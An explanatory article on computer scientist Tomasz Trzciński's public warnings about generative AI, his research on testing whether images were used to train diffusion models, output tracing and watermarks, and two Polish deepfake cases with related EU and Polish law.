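# Tomasz Trzciński on the risks of generative AI: public warnings, training data and deepfakes

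## Who Tomasz Trzciński is and which AI risks they have named in public

Tomasz Trzciński is a Polish computer scientist who works on computer vision, the part of AI that extracts information from images and video. They are a professor at the Warsaw University of Technology, where they lead the Computer Vision Lab, and director of research and development at the IDEAS Institute. Before that they led a group at IDEAS NCBR, an AI centre set up by Poland's National Centre for Research and Development, and studied models that save resources by reusing earlier computations. According to Sektor 3.0's speaker profile, *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński*, they earned a doctorate in Lausanne in 2014, after spells at Telefónica, Qualcomm and Google, and received the title of professor in 2024. They also co-founded the companies Tooploox and Comixify, and are chief scientist at Solvd, according to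 its *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Award*. They have been a regular guest on Polish podcasts about science and business since the 2010s.

Some of Trzciński's research concerns generative models, programs that learn from many examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. According to the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI, 2025), generative systems differ from other AI in that they can not only solve the tasks they receive but also create new data that imitate the properties of their input data. For example, a generative model can produce a photograph of an animal that never existed, while a program that sorts animal photographs only labels them.

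Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. In training, the developers add random noise to a picture until only noise remains, and the network learns to estimate how much of its input is noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts its estimate, guided by the user's text. Trzciński has researched these models. The publications listed on Warsaw University of Technology's page *Tomasz Trzciński* include a 2022 paper on how diffusion models generate and remove noise, and Trzciński also co-wrote a study of whether an outsider can tell that a given picture was in Stable Diffusion's training data.

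A deepfake is a generated or altered image, sound or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. *Jak dobrym kłamcą jest AI?* ("How good a liar is AI?") by Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, Ołowski and colleagues (2024) defines the term more narrowly as a manipulated photograph or recording in which AI replaces a person's face or voice with another identity. Generative models can also produce the whole scene without an original recording. Trzciński's own field is close to this subject. They have published work on modelling faces from a few examples and held a Microsoft Research scholarship award for realistic human rendering, and their research project on safe generative models deals directly with deepfakes. It is a little surprising that deepfakes are missing from the clearest list of AI threats they have given in public.

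### The three threats of January 2024

The list comes from a speech and a panel at Horizon Europe Info Day 2024, an event that the National Contact Point for EU Research Programs organised. IDEAS NCBR (2024) published Trzciński's remarks on 31 January. They named "three main threats":

- Overhype may raise expectations far above what the technology can do, and the disappointment that follows may leave research without funds.
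- People may get used to not having to think. Trzciński's example was that some Google Maps users cannot read a map.
- People may take too seriously the claim that AI will eliminate half of today's jobs, and give up on supposedly dying professions such as law or teaching.

All three threats on Trzciński's list lie in how people react to AI, and they could arise even if the systems work as their makers intended. The list does not include deepfakes, privacy, copyright, AI systems escaping their operators' control, or criminals using AI. It does include "media disinformation", but Trzciński used that phrase for press claims about jobs, not for deepfakes.

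The occasion may partly explain this, since people who attend an information day on EU grants have good reason to care about research money. A few quotations from one event are not a full ranking of anyone's worries, but the three threats are specific enough to compare with what happened afterwards.

Trzciński's warning about hype depends on people expecting more of AI than it can do, and AI has become much more capable since then. In mathematics, at least, a bolder forecast has held up better. Piotr Sankowski, the founder of IDEAS NCBR, said in Science in Poland's *Mathematics will be the first field of knowledge where AI will achieve* that superhuman AI in mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming was only a matter of time, which someone who took Trzciński's warning seriously might have dismissed as hype. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture,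 a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Trzciński's own research suggests that experts were too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The networks used for it usually had two to five layers, because training broke down when researchers added more. The consensus, Trzciński recalled in Science in Poland's *Leap in AI development. Polish researchers break impasse in reinforcement learning*, was that reinforcement learning only worked with shallow networks and that researchers could not change this. Trzciński worked with Michał Bortkiewicz, also of the Warsaw University of Technology, and a group led from Princeton to train networks of up to 1,024 layers. They used techniques from self-supervised learning,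 where a model first finds structure in data through auxiliary tasks. Warsaw University of Technology's *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Awards in the hands of our researchers* reports gains of 2 to 50 times in simulated movement and manipulation tests. One model with 256 layers learned to jump over the walls of a maze instead of going round them. These results come from simulations and don't show that the method would work in a household robot.

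None of this refutes the warning, because a technology can improve quickly and still fall short of what a ministry or an investor expected. But the claim that disappointment would lead to lost research money remains unsupported. Trzciński did call Polish funding for science and basic research insufficient in the NeurIPS interview, but they were comparing it with funding in other developed countries and did not blame disillusion with AI. Przemysław Biecek, another Warsaw researcher, does not expect interest in AI to collapse. In an interview that Bugajska wrote up for the Polish Press Agency, Biecek said AI is not a fad that will last a few years.

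The worry about the habit of thinking is harder to check because it concerns skills that fade slowly. Trzciński hedged it, speaking of a possible negative effect on humanity "in the long run". A proper test would measure what people can do without the tool before and after long use, or compare them with similar people who never used it. The map example does neither. Some people who cannot read a map may never have been able to, so the app gave them an ability without eroding one. Map reading is also a narrow skill, whereas a chatbot can take over summarising, drafting and arguing, which most people need in many parts of their lives. If relying on a tool does erode skills, the map example probably understates the effect of chatbots.

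Later, in September 2026, Spider's Web's *Groźny skutek uboczny pisania z botami* ("A dangerous side effect of writing with bots") described researchers' concern that repeated conversations with chatbots may make people communicate in a more formulaic way. This concern lends Trzciński's warning some plausibility but doesn't directly support it, because how formulaic someone's writing is doesn't show how well they reason.

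Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. That is far from half of all jobs disappearing, and the paper's title reports no widespread displacement so far. Trzciński was right to distrust the headline figure as a description of the near future, though "disinformation" is a strong word for a forecast that may simply be wrong.

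Trzciński's career advice fares less well in the comparison. They said that anyone who is really good at something and passionate about it should pursue it whatever AI does. But most people choosing a profession are in the age group where the employment gap has opened, or are about to enter it. Talent and enthusiasm help people compete for jobs but don't create more of them. The 19% figure covers exposed jobs as a group, so it can't settle the prospects of a future lawyer or teacher, and the gap alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused. Biecek considers it unclear how the labour market will react. A student in 2026 would do better to look at entry-level hiring in their chosen profession than to rely on either the frightening headline or Trzciński's reassurance. Trzciński offered no figures to support their concern that exaggerated claims drive people away from good careers.

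### Regulation, energy and later interviews

Trzciński had commented on AI regulation half a year before the Info Day. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for its version of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. IDEAS NCBR (2023) published comments by Trzciński and by Tomasz Michalak, who led another team at the centre. Trzciński compared the law to the regulation of a high-speed train, which makes a derailment less likely while competing trains go faster. Trzciński thought the law was heading in the right direction but saw a significant risk that it would slow European AI. They also doubted that rules for commercial AI would leave research unaffected, since people and knowledge move constantly between the two.

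Trzciński and Michalak disagreed more sharply over enforcement. Trzciński hoped that the planned European agency would advise governments and not become an "AI police", which Trzciński considered impossible because access to models and data is too decentralised. That is a good argument against trying to supervise everyone who downloads a model, but a weaker one against supervising the few companies that train the largest models, since a regulator can find their offices and data centres. Michalak asked whether regulation can work at all without enforcement, and pointed to the internet, where governments added stricter rules and enforcement as its influence grew. Michalak did not want an AI police in 2023 either, but left the possibility open for later.

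Trzciński and Michalak also differed about trust. Trzciński argued that users trust systems that are predictable and that they understand, so methods that explain how an AI system reaches its decisions could do more for trust than regulation alone. Michalak cited aviation, which won public confidence through regulators and safety standards as well as better technology. This example is a problem for Trzciński's position because few passengers could explain how a jet engine works, but they still board because the aircraft has a good record and somebody competent has inspected it. Predictability seems to matter more here than understanding.

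In Science|Business' *Warsaw hub aims for ‘lighthouse role’ in AI energy efficiency* (July 2024), Trzciński, speaking as director of the Warsaw unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, described energy efficiency as one of the often overlooked negative sides of AI. They compared AI developers to American carmakers between the 1930s and the 1950s, who built ever bigger engines. In their view, developers now add ever more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, without being fully aware of the drawbacks. The problem is pressing in Poland, which at the time produced more than 70% of its electricity from fossil fuels. Trzciński wanted AI models to carry a label like the one that tells shoppers which washing machine is more efficient.

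AI's electricity use is the risk on which Trzciński's warnings and daily research overlap most. IDEAS NCBR describes the "zero-waste" programme of Trzciński's group as an attempt to reuse what a model already has. Some existing methods save time by shortening the path an input takes through a network, but they discard the results of earlier stages, which the group wants to use. A model can also use partial information, such as the fact that a set of photographs was taken on a beach, to recognise the objects in them with less computation. And a model that keeps learning can build on old knowledge instead of losing it with each new batch of data. IDEAS NCBR presents large savings as a hypothesis, so its description documents the group's aims rather than how much electricity the group saved.

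An energy label like the one on washing machines is an attractive idea, but it would be hard to apply to large AI models. A washing machine does one job, while a large model may translate a letter one minute and write a program the next, and its makers use energy to train it before anyone uses it. In the 1,024-layer networks, depth did not raise energy use per output, according to their developers, but the university names the computation needed to train very deep networks, together with data collection, as the main remaining limit. A label that covered only everyday use would leave out the energy used in training.

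Trzciński was a guest on episode 13 of the podcast *To Bardziej Skomplikowane* ("It's More Complicated"), a 72-minute conversation from 5 March 2025 titled "Artificial Intelligence: Threats and Consciousness". In the episode description, the host writes of excitement mixed with fear, calls the threats from wide use of AI increasingly real, and asks whether these systems are intelligent and whether they could be conscious. The host's description shows that Trzciński agreed to discuss the threats, but not which ones Trzciński considers serious or what they think about machine consciousness. In January 2024 Trzciński had appeared on another podcast, *Szerszy kontekst AI* ("The Wider Context of AI"), to discuss study abroad, scientific careers and the conditions for AI research in Poland.

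Institutional statements also need careful attribution. ELLIS (2025) describes the Warsaw unit as committed to transparency, fairness and the alignment of AI with human values, and lists a grant to Trzciński's colleague Łukasz Kuciński for aligning language models through debate. It describes Trzciński's own research as being about efficiency, and its only quotation from them is about links between business and academia.

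In the NeurIPS interview, Trzciński told the Polish Press Agency that they would like the new methods to lead to models that can improve themselves, for example by generating new ideas and bringing about the next stages of scientific development. Many researchers who worry about AI count self-improvement among its most serious dangers, because a system that changes itself may become harder to predict or correct. Trzciński described it as a hope, alongside new medical treatments, and did not warn about it.

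## Privacy and training-data rights: testing whether a picture was used to train a model

Trzciński's January 2024 list of threats didn't include privacy or copyright, but a study Trzciński co-wrote in 2023 bears on both. It deals with a question that many artists now ask, which is whether they can find out if their pictures were used to train a model by examining the model itself. For example, an illustrator notices that an image generator can imitate their style and suspects that its developers copied their portfolio from the internet, but the developers don't publish a list of the pictures they used.

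Image models occasionally memorise a training picture, meaning they store it closely enough to reproduce it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed this for Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in the training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. Each image starts from fresh random noise, so near-identical results suggest that the model is reproducing a stored picture. They found 109 near-copies, including a Wikipedia portrait that the model reproduced almost unchanged from the sitter's name. Of the near-copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

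That is about 3 in 10,000, and these were the pictures most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. When the researchers tried the 10,000 pictures that least resembled the rest, Stable Diffusion reproduced none of them. (Google's larger Imagen model reproduced 3 of 500, so the low rate doesn't hold for every model.) An illustrator whose drawings each appeared once would therefore probably find no copies, and would need a subtler test to learn whether the developers had used the drawings.

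### Testing a single picture

Membership inference is a test of whether one given example was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to do slightly better on examples from their training than on new ones. For a diffusion model, the simplest version has four steps:

1. The tester mixes the picture x with random noise ε to get x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε. The number a_t falls from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise) as the step t rises.
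2. The model f estimates the noise in x_t.
3. The tester computes the model's error, or loss: ‖ε − f(x_t, t)‖².
4. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the tester flags the picture as used.

In small models, Nasr and colleagues got the best results with noise levels between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. With less noise, the task is easy for any picture, and with more, too little of the picture is left to recognise.

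No threshold separates used from unused pictures perfectly, because some pictures are easy for the model whether or not it trained on them. A used picture that the test flags is a true positive, and an unused picture that it flags is a false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces false positives but makes the test miss more used pictures. Researchers therefore usually fix the false-positive rate and report the share of used pictures the test catches. They often set the rate at 1%, where random guessing would also catch 1% of the used pictures.

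Better tests use shadow models, which are copies of the model that the tester trains, some with the picture and some without it. On small models, these tests identified more than 70% of the pictures used in training, while wrongly flagging 1% of those that weren't. But they require dozens of training runs, and a single run for Stable Diffusion costs an estimated $600,000.

In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), Dubiński, Kowalczuk, Trzciński and three colleagues examined how well affordable tests work on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their main difficulty was finding pictures that the developers had not used, since the developers drew on a collection of more than 2 billion and set none aside for testing. Other researchers had avoided this problem by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small new set) and then testing whether they could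 detect that set. But a model easily overfits a small set, which makes the test look far better than it is. Taking the unused pictures from another source is also risky, because the test may detect only the difference between the two sources.

Dubiński and colleagues built a fairer comparison, LAION-mi, between pictures used to train Stable Diffusion and pictures that were not. The unused pictures came from a sister collection whose makers had machine-translated its foreign-language captions into English. Some pictures were in both collections, so the researchers searched for lookalikes and discarded about three quarters of their 160,000 candidates. A simple classifier could also tell the translated captions from those of the used pictures with 90% accuracy, so the researchers kept only the used pictures whose captions classifiers of this kind wrongly labelled as translations. After three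 rounds, a new classifier did little better than chance. The match is close but not perfect. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of captions fell from 66 to 14, while two random halves of the same set score about 10.

They then tried 16 ways of adding and removing noise. Some gave the model the wrong noise level, in the hope that it would perform better on pictures it had been trained on. The best of these identified 2.51% of training pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.92% for the simple loss test. A classifier that combined errors from many steps reached 2.75%, but the differences between the better methods are smaller than the variation between samples of pictures. When the researchers used only the model's outputs, as an ordinary customer would have to, they identified 0.35%, which is worse than guessing.

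They also fine-tuned the same model on 633 Pokémon pictures. One of their methods then detected 99.5% of them, compared with 2.42% on the original model, and this contrast makes the study convincing. They concluded that membership inference for large diffusion models "remains a very challenging task".

Researchers have since improved the tests, but not enough to settle whether a single picture was used. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, use only the model's outputs. They reword the caption and check whether the generated images still resemble the original picture. Small changes in wording should make little difference if the model has linked the caption to a training picture. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, need to query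 the model's noise estimates. They measure whether shifting the estimate towards the one for a different caption would reduce the error, which should fall less for a picture used in training.

| Test | Model | False-positive rate | Used pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures | 1% | 99.5% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, as released | 1% | 2.51% |
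| Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned on COCO photographs | 1% | 47.8% |
| Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, as released | 5% | 10.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, as released | 5% | 15.8% |

On the released models, the tests are only two or three times as likely to flag a picture that was used in training as one that wasn't. The ratio was roughly the same in 2023, although the comparison is loose because the false-positive rates differ. The tests still look much better on fine-tuned models, and researchers still use them. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses fine-tuned versions in its Stable Diffusion experiments.

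Qi and colleagues also report success on closed models, including DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, but those results are harder to trust because outsiders can't confirm which pictures the companies trained on. The researchers took the pictures they treated as training data from a public web collection, and the unused ones from Flickr uploads after January 2025. They filtered the two sets to make them similar, which reduces the risk that the test only detects a difference in the pictures' age.

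### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about single pictures can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illustrator has a test that flags 1% of unused pictures and 2% of used ones. If the illustrator thought beforehand that use and non-use were equally likely, one flag only raises the probability that the picture was used to two thirds. But suppose the illustrator tests 1,000 pictures. If the developers used all of them, the test should flag about 20. If they used none, it should flag about 10, and would flag 20 or more only about once in 300 tries.

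This works only if the pictures are independent. If the 1,000 pictures were 100 batches of 10 near-identical shots, whole batches would tend to be flagged together, and the gap would be only about one standard deviation. The illustrator also has to know that the test flags 1% of pictures like theirs when the developers haven't used them.

Dataset inference applies this idea to test whether a whole collection was in the training data. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to diffusion models. Trzciński is not an author, though their research project on safe generative models partly funded the work. The owner supplies published pictures that the developers may have used and an equal number of comparable unpublished ones. The tester runs several membership tests on every picture, then uses part of each set to train a program that combines the results into a score. If the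 remaining published pictures score higher than the remaining unpublished ones by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, the tester concludes that the developers used the collection. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the method can't show that a developer didn't use the collection.

In the best case, 70 published pictures were enough. One model trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures, required 2,000, a tenfold improvement on existing membership tests. Larger training sets need more pictures, so the figure of 70, which comes from a model trained on 80,000 photographs, is a poor guide to how many would be needed for a generator trained on billions. The method can still work when the developers used only some of the published pictures. Results from Qi and colleagues offer some hope for larger models. On Stable Diffusion, their test ranked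 a used set of 30 pictures above an unused one more than 95% of the time, but the sets were mixed pictures from LAION-mi, not one artist's portfolio.

Antoni Kowalczuk, one of the inventors of CDI, explained in CISPA's *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used to train* (2025) that some of the method's measurements need full access to the model and its code, and that the requirements for the pictures are very strict. CISPA, a German research centre, therefore describes the method as mainly a theoretical proof of concept, largely confined to researchers.

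The results for sound are similar. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) tested four open models in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, which Trzciński also did not co-author. Single-clip tests did little better than guessing on three of them. Dataset inference worked on all four, but it needed 20 samples for TANGO, which had the smallest training set, 300 for two others and 900 for AudioGen. The researchers acknowledge that for most of the models this is more than an individual artist is likely to have. A musician could cut long recordings into many short clips, but clips from the same song aren't independent. For now the method suits a record label or a stock-photo agency better than an individual illustrator.

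### Whether a test can prove use

An artist who goes to court also has to convince a judge that the model was trained on their pictures. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that neither membership inference nor dataset inference can prove this, because nobody can establish the false-positive rate. The artist must show that the test result would be very unlikely if the developers had not used the pictures. Strictly speaking, that would mean retraining the same model many times without them and counting how often the test still flags them. Outsiders don't know the full training data or the exact training procedure, and could rarely afford the computing.

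Testers therefore substitute other works that the developers didn't use. Zhang and colleagues find problems with each option. Works made after the model's cutoff date differ in subject and style. Works from just before and just after that date are more alike, but they cover a narrow period, and the developers may have collected their data much earlier. Unpublished drafts, the usual material for dataset inference, may be less polished than the finished work.

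Even with perfectly matched drafts, a test could wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a published work, because other people write about the work and imitate it once it is published. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still do better on the Potter version, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, a model trained on fan art and imitations could do better on an illustrator's published drawings even if its developers had left out the originals.

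In *CDI*, Dubiński and colleagues checked for false positives by comparing sets of unused pictures with each other, and found none. But they drew both sets at random from the same collection, which removes the difference that Zhang and colleagues worry about. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a more realistic trial, in which researchers split one author's blog posts at random and fine-tuned a language model on one part. Dataset inference wrongly indicated that they had trained it on posts they had left out. They propose generating artificial comparison texts, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) seeks a way to do without held-out works.

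Membership tests are also vulnerable to fraud. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) showed that someone can plant texts online that make a test give the wrong answer, so a disgruntled author could manufacture evidence against an honest developer.

Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of proof:

- **Random canaries.** The owner publishes one meaningless string, chosen at random from N possibilities, for example in the hidden code of a web page. If the model's loss on it is among the k lowest of all N, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. With 1,000 possible strings and a place in the top 10, that is 1%.
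- **Watermarks.** The owner hides a statistical pattern in the work before publishing it and later tests the model for traces of that pattern.
- **Extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce a long and distinctive part of the work.

These methods are of little help to our illustrator. Canaries and watermarks only work if they are in place before the developers collect the data, and extraction only works for the few pictures the model has memorised.

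Two years later, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built the missing comparison for a language model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted extra documents. A coin flip decided which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs went in. The institute's original run, which used otherwise identical data, showed how the model behaves without them. Even with this ideal comparison, they detected only 3.8% of single documents at a 1% false-positive rate, using one threshold for all subjects. But 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used, at a 5% false-positive rate. With a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, this took 14 pairs.

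So the objection is not insurmountable when the training recipe and data are open. The same experiment also supports part of it, however. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted became more predictable to the model, apparently because it had trained on similar papers, and this effect was larger than the effect of inserting a paper itself. Without matched pairs, a tester could easily mistake one for the other. The companies that artists want to hold to account rarely publish what such a comparison requires. A positive result from dataset inference seems to me[...]

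 a better reason to make a developer disclose its data than to rule against it.

### What right holders can demand in the EU

EU law lets artists refuse to have their work used for AI training, but gives them only a limited right to know what a model was trained on. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the right holder has reserved that use. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

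The summary covers collections and the main websites, not individual works. An illustrator may learn from it that a developer copied the site that hosts their portfolio, but not whether a particular drawing was in the data, and neither law entitles them to be told. Someone who appears in a photograph can use data protection law to ask whether a company processes their personal data, but the company may reply that it can't identify them.

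Trzciński's clearest published position on these rights appears in an appendix to the 2023 study, written with five co-authors. Dubiński and colleagues describe membership inference there as a potential tool for protecting privacy, because it could reveal where developers used images without consent and so lead to stricter data policies. They also warn that an accurate test could leak personal data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' scans, for instance, anyone who could show that a certain scan was in the training data would learn that the person scanned had been a patient there. Trzciński's research project, which is meant to let artists check whether their work was used, will have to deal with this risk, because a better test for artists would also help people looking for private information.

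## Deepfakes and stolen models: the safeguards in Trzciński's research project

Trzciński's project on safe generative models aims to help artists and also deals with harmful content and the theft of models. The National Science Centre (2024), which funds basic research in Poland, awarded it 1,017,480 złoty, with IDEAS NCBR as the host. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds a partner project. According to DFG's *Protecting Creativity*, Adam Dziedzic has led the partner project since 2024, with Franziska Boenisch as co-investigator and Trzciński as cooperation partner. Dziedzic and Boenisch work at CISPA.

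The researchers' hypothesis is that the safety of a generative model depends on how its developers handle and check the training data. In the National Science Centre's English summary, they divide the work into three tasks:

1. Study memorisation, which can expose private or copyrighted material.
2. Build verification methods. One kind would tell artists whether developers used their work. The other, output verification, would let a model's owner confirm or deny that the model produced a harmful piece of content.
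3. Protect models from theft, and help the companies that trained them prove ownership if theft happens anyway.

The hypothesis suits memorisation and artists' rights better than deepfakes, because those two problems begin with the data. The harm from a deepfake comes from what the user asks for, so someone can make a deepfake of a politician advertising a fraud even with a model whose developers licensed every training picture. The summary doesn't name deepfakes, which come under "potentially harmful content". The National Science Centre's Polish version is a little further from the subject, because it has "erroneous" content where the English has "misleading".

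*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), which both grants supported, showed that a newer family of image generators leaks a significant amount of private training data. The German grant also supported *BitMark* (2025), a watermark for such generators, and ToxicBench, a free test set from CISPA for offensive text in generated pictures.

### Tracing a picture to the model that made it

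Output verification concerns what a model generates, whereas membership inference concerns its training data. In *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026) developed a method of output verification that needs no watermark. Dziedzic and Boenisch co-wrote the paper, but Trzciński did not, and its acknowledgments list other sponsors.

They worked on image autoregressive models, which build a picture from a sequence of pieces, much as a chatbot builds a sentence from words. The model picks each piece from a fixed codebook, a list of numerical vectors, and a decoder turns the chosen vectors into pixels. A camera has no codebook, and other generators have different ones. The test has four steps:

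1. The tester trains a network to undo the decoder, and uses it to turn the suspicious picture back into vectors f.
2. The tester replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, which gives f_Z.
3. The tester measures the distance ‖f − f_Z‖.
4. If the distance is small, the model probably made the picture, since its own pictures started out as codebook entries.

For most models, the researchers also measured how much the picture changes when the tester encodes and decodes it. Simple pictures change little, whatever their source, so the researchers divided this measurement by the change from a second round of encoding and decoding.

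When the test wrongly attributed 1% of other pictures to the model being tested, it recognised at least 99% of the pictures from six models in every comparison but one. It recognised 85.6% of the pictures from the model Infinity when the other pictures came from the web collection LAION. When the researchers had prepared the test with edited examples, it still recognised between 80.5% and 99.2% of the pictures from the model RAR after a single edit, such as compression or a change of contrast. Recognising a model's output is evidently much easier than recognising its training data.

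Zhao and colleagues conclude that the risk of false accusations is very low. That conclusion is reasonable when someone already has grounds to suspect one picture. But if a platform screened a million pictures, 1,000 of them from the model, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 wrong flags and at most 1,000 correct ones.

Stable Diffusion has no codebook, so it needs a different test. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) pass a picture twice through the encoder and decoder that the model uses to compress images. They split the changes from each round into 16 frequency bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and compare the rounds band by band. Pictures generated by the model show a characteristic pattern. The researchers report the probability that a picture from the model scores higher than one from elsewhere, so a probability of 0.5 is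 no better than guessing.

With reference pictures from the competing models, the score was almost 1 for unedited pictures and 0.97 after sharing through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. With reference pictures from the target model alone, the score after sharing was 0.86. In a separate trial of repeated editing, the score fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. Cropping, brightening and forwarding a picture already amounts to three edits. Wang and colleagues also can't reliably tell apart models that share an encoder and decoder, as variants of a downloadable model often do.

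### Watermarks, signed records and detectors

| Method | What it needs | If the model is unknown | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output verification | The model's encoder and decoder | There is nothing to test against | It may identify the model, but not the person who used it |
| Watermark | A developer who adds a hidden mark | Nobody knows which mark to look for | Users can often leave out or weaken the mark |
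| Signed record of origin | A camera or program that signs the file, and websites that keep the signature | The file probably has no record | The user can simply not sign |
| Deepfake detector | Examples of real and generated content | It may miss an unfamiliar generator | Its makers can study the model, but altered versions may escape it |

A watermark gives clearer evidence than these natural traces, but most images in circulation don't have one, according to *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026). Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, point out that a user who controls the generation process can leave out a watermark placed in the starting noise. Watermarks built into the model are harder to avoid, but they reduce quality somewhat, and further training can weaken them.

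Signed records work best for honest publishers. CISPA's *ELSA workshop in London on the interactions of generative AI* mentions C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file, as one way to label the origin of artworks. A president's office could sign its genuine recordings this way. A forged recording would lack a signature, but many genuine files lack one too, and viewers would have to know to look for it.

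A detector works without anyone's cooperation, so it is the obvious tool for a clip of unknown origin. But it learns from generators its makers already know. Many tracing methods have the same weakness because, as *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) explains, they assume that the tester knows every generator in advance. Wang and colleagues also tried OCC-CLIP, a tracing method that learns from a few examples, and it scored between 0.53 and 0.81 on unedited pictures. However, its task was to name the model, which is harder than telling real pictures from generated ones.

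The project's summary leaves output verification to the model's owner, which is a problem because a company has an obvious reason to deny that its model made something harmful. Anyone can repeat the test on an open model, but for a closed one the public would have to take the company's word unless a regulator or court got access. California has partly solved this by requiring certain providers to offer public detection tools.

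A denial also proves little about whether a recording is genuine. Even if five companies truthfully report that it didn't come from their models, it could have come from a sixth company's. A politician could therefore keep dismissing an authentic recording as a deepfake, however many tests came back negative.

### Two Polish deepfakes

A video that circulated in 2025 appeared to show Poland's president urging people to pay a thousand złoty into a platform called "Bitcoin Trader AI". Radio Kraków traced the material to two real speeches, from June and November. The fraudsters had altered the picture and replaced the president's words. The gestures looked natural, and staff of the president's office were visible in the background. A link below the video led to a fake investment site that took the deposits.

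The station recommended a "silence test". When the false president pauses, the audio goes completely silent, without the breathing, footsteps or background noise of a real broadcast. Anyone can use this test, but it depends on one flaw in the sound and will stop working when generators produce convincing background noise.

Output verification would have been difficult here. Zhao's and Wang's groups tested still pictures generated entirely by a model, whereas much of this video was real footage, and the voice may have come from a separate model. Finding the original speeches was also better proof of forgery than a statistical test would have been, and viewers could check it. Tracing might have helped the police if the fraudsters used a commercial service, since its operator might have had an account name or a payment record. With a downloaded model, tracing would have led only to a file that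 thousands of people have. The fake investment site looks like a better lead in either case, because somebody had to collect the money.

The second case comes from Kraków, before the 2026 referendum on removing the mayor, Aleksander Miszalski. AI-generated clips portrayed one councillor, Alicja Szczepańska, as a vulgar alcoholic and suggested that another was gay. Other material showed a fake Miszalski asking people to vote against the removal. The real Miszalski wanted supporters to stay at home, because a recall vote in Poland is valid only if enough people take part, so even votes against the removal could help it succeed.

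Dominik Batorski of the University of Warsaw told Radio Kraków that such clips can influence people who know they are false, especially after frequent exposure. He referred to research without naming any studies, so the size of the effect is unclear. If he is right, tracing the model could have helped to find the person responsible but would have done little else to help Szczepańska. Many viewers already knew that the clips were generated, and naming the generator would not have made the clips less humiliating.

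The clip of the false mayor is different because it worked only on people who believed it. Batorski thinks the greatest risk of disinformation arises when people aren't sure what is true, and calls clear labelling "the absolute minimum". A quick label, or a denial from Miszalski, would have addressed the deception. Tracing could have supported the denial, but only if the result had arrived before the vote and reached the people who had seen the clip.

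### What the law adds

Batorski thought the existing rules on personal rights were enough for the councillors, leaving the courts to decide where satire ends. Mirosław Wróblewski, the head of Poland's Personal Data Protection Office, called the protection in current EU and Polish law "selective and insufficient" in the office's *Work on implementing regulations to protect citizens from deepfakes should be reopened* (2026). He asked for Polish rules that define and directly punish the spreading of harmful deepfakes, and cited Italy, which has made this a crime. The Polish president had just vetoed a bill to implement the EU's Digital Services Act. The bill contained nothing specific on deepfakes, and Wróblewski saw its redrafting as a chance to add such rules.

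The two positions are compatible. A councillor may have a good claim for damage to their reputation but nobody to sue, because the author is anonymous. A new offence would not solve that by itself, though it could give the police a clearer reason to investigate.

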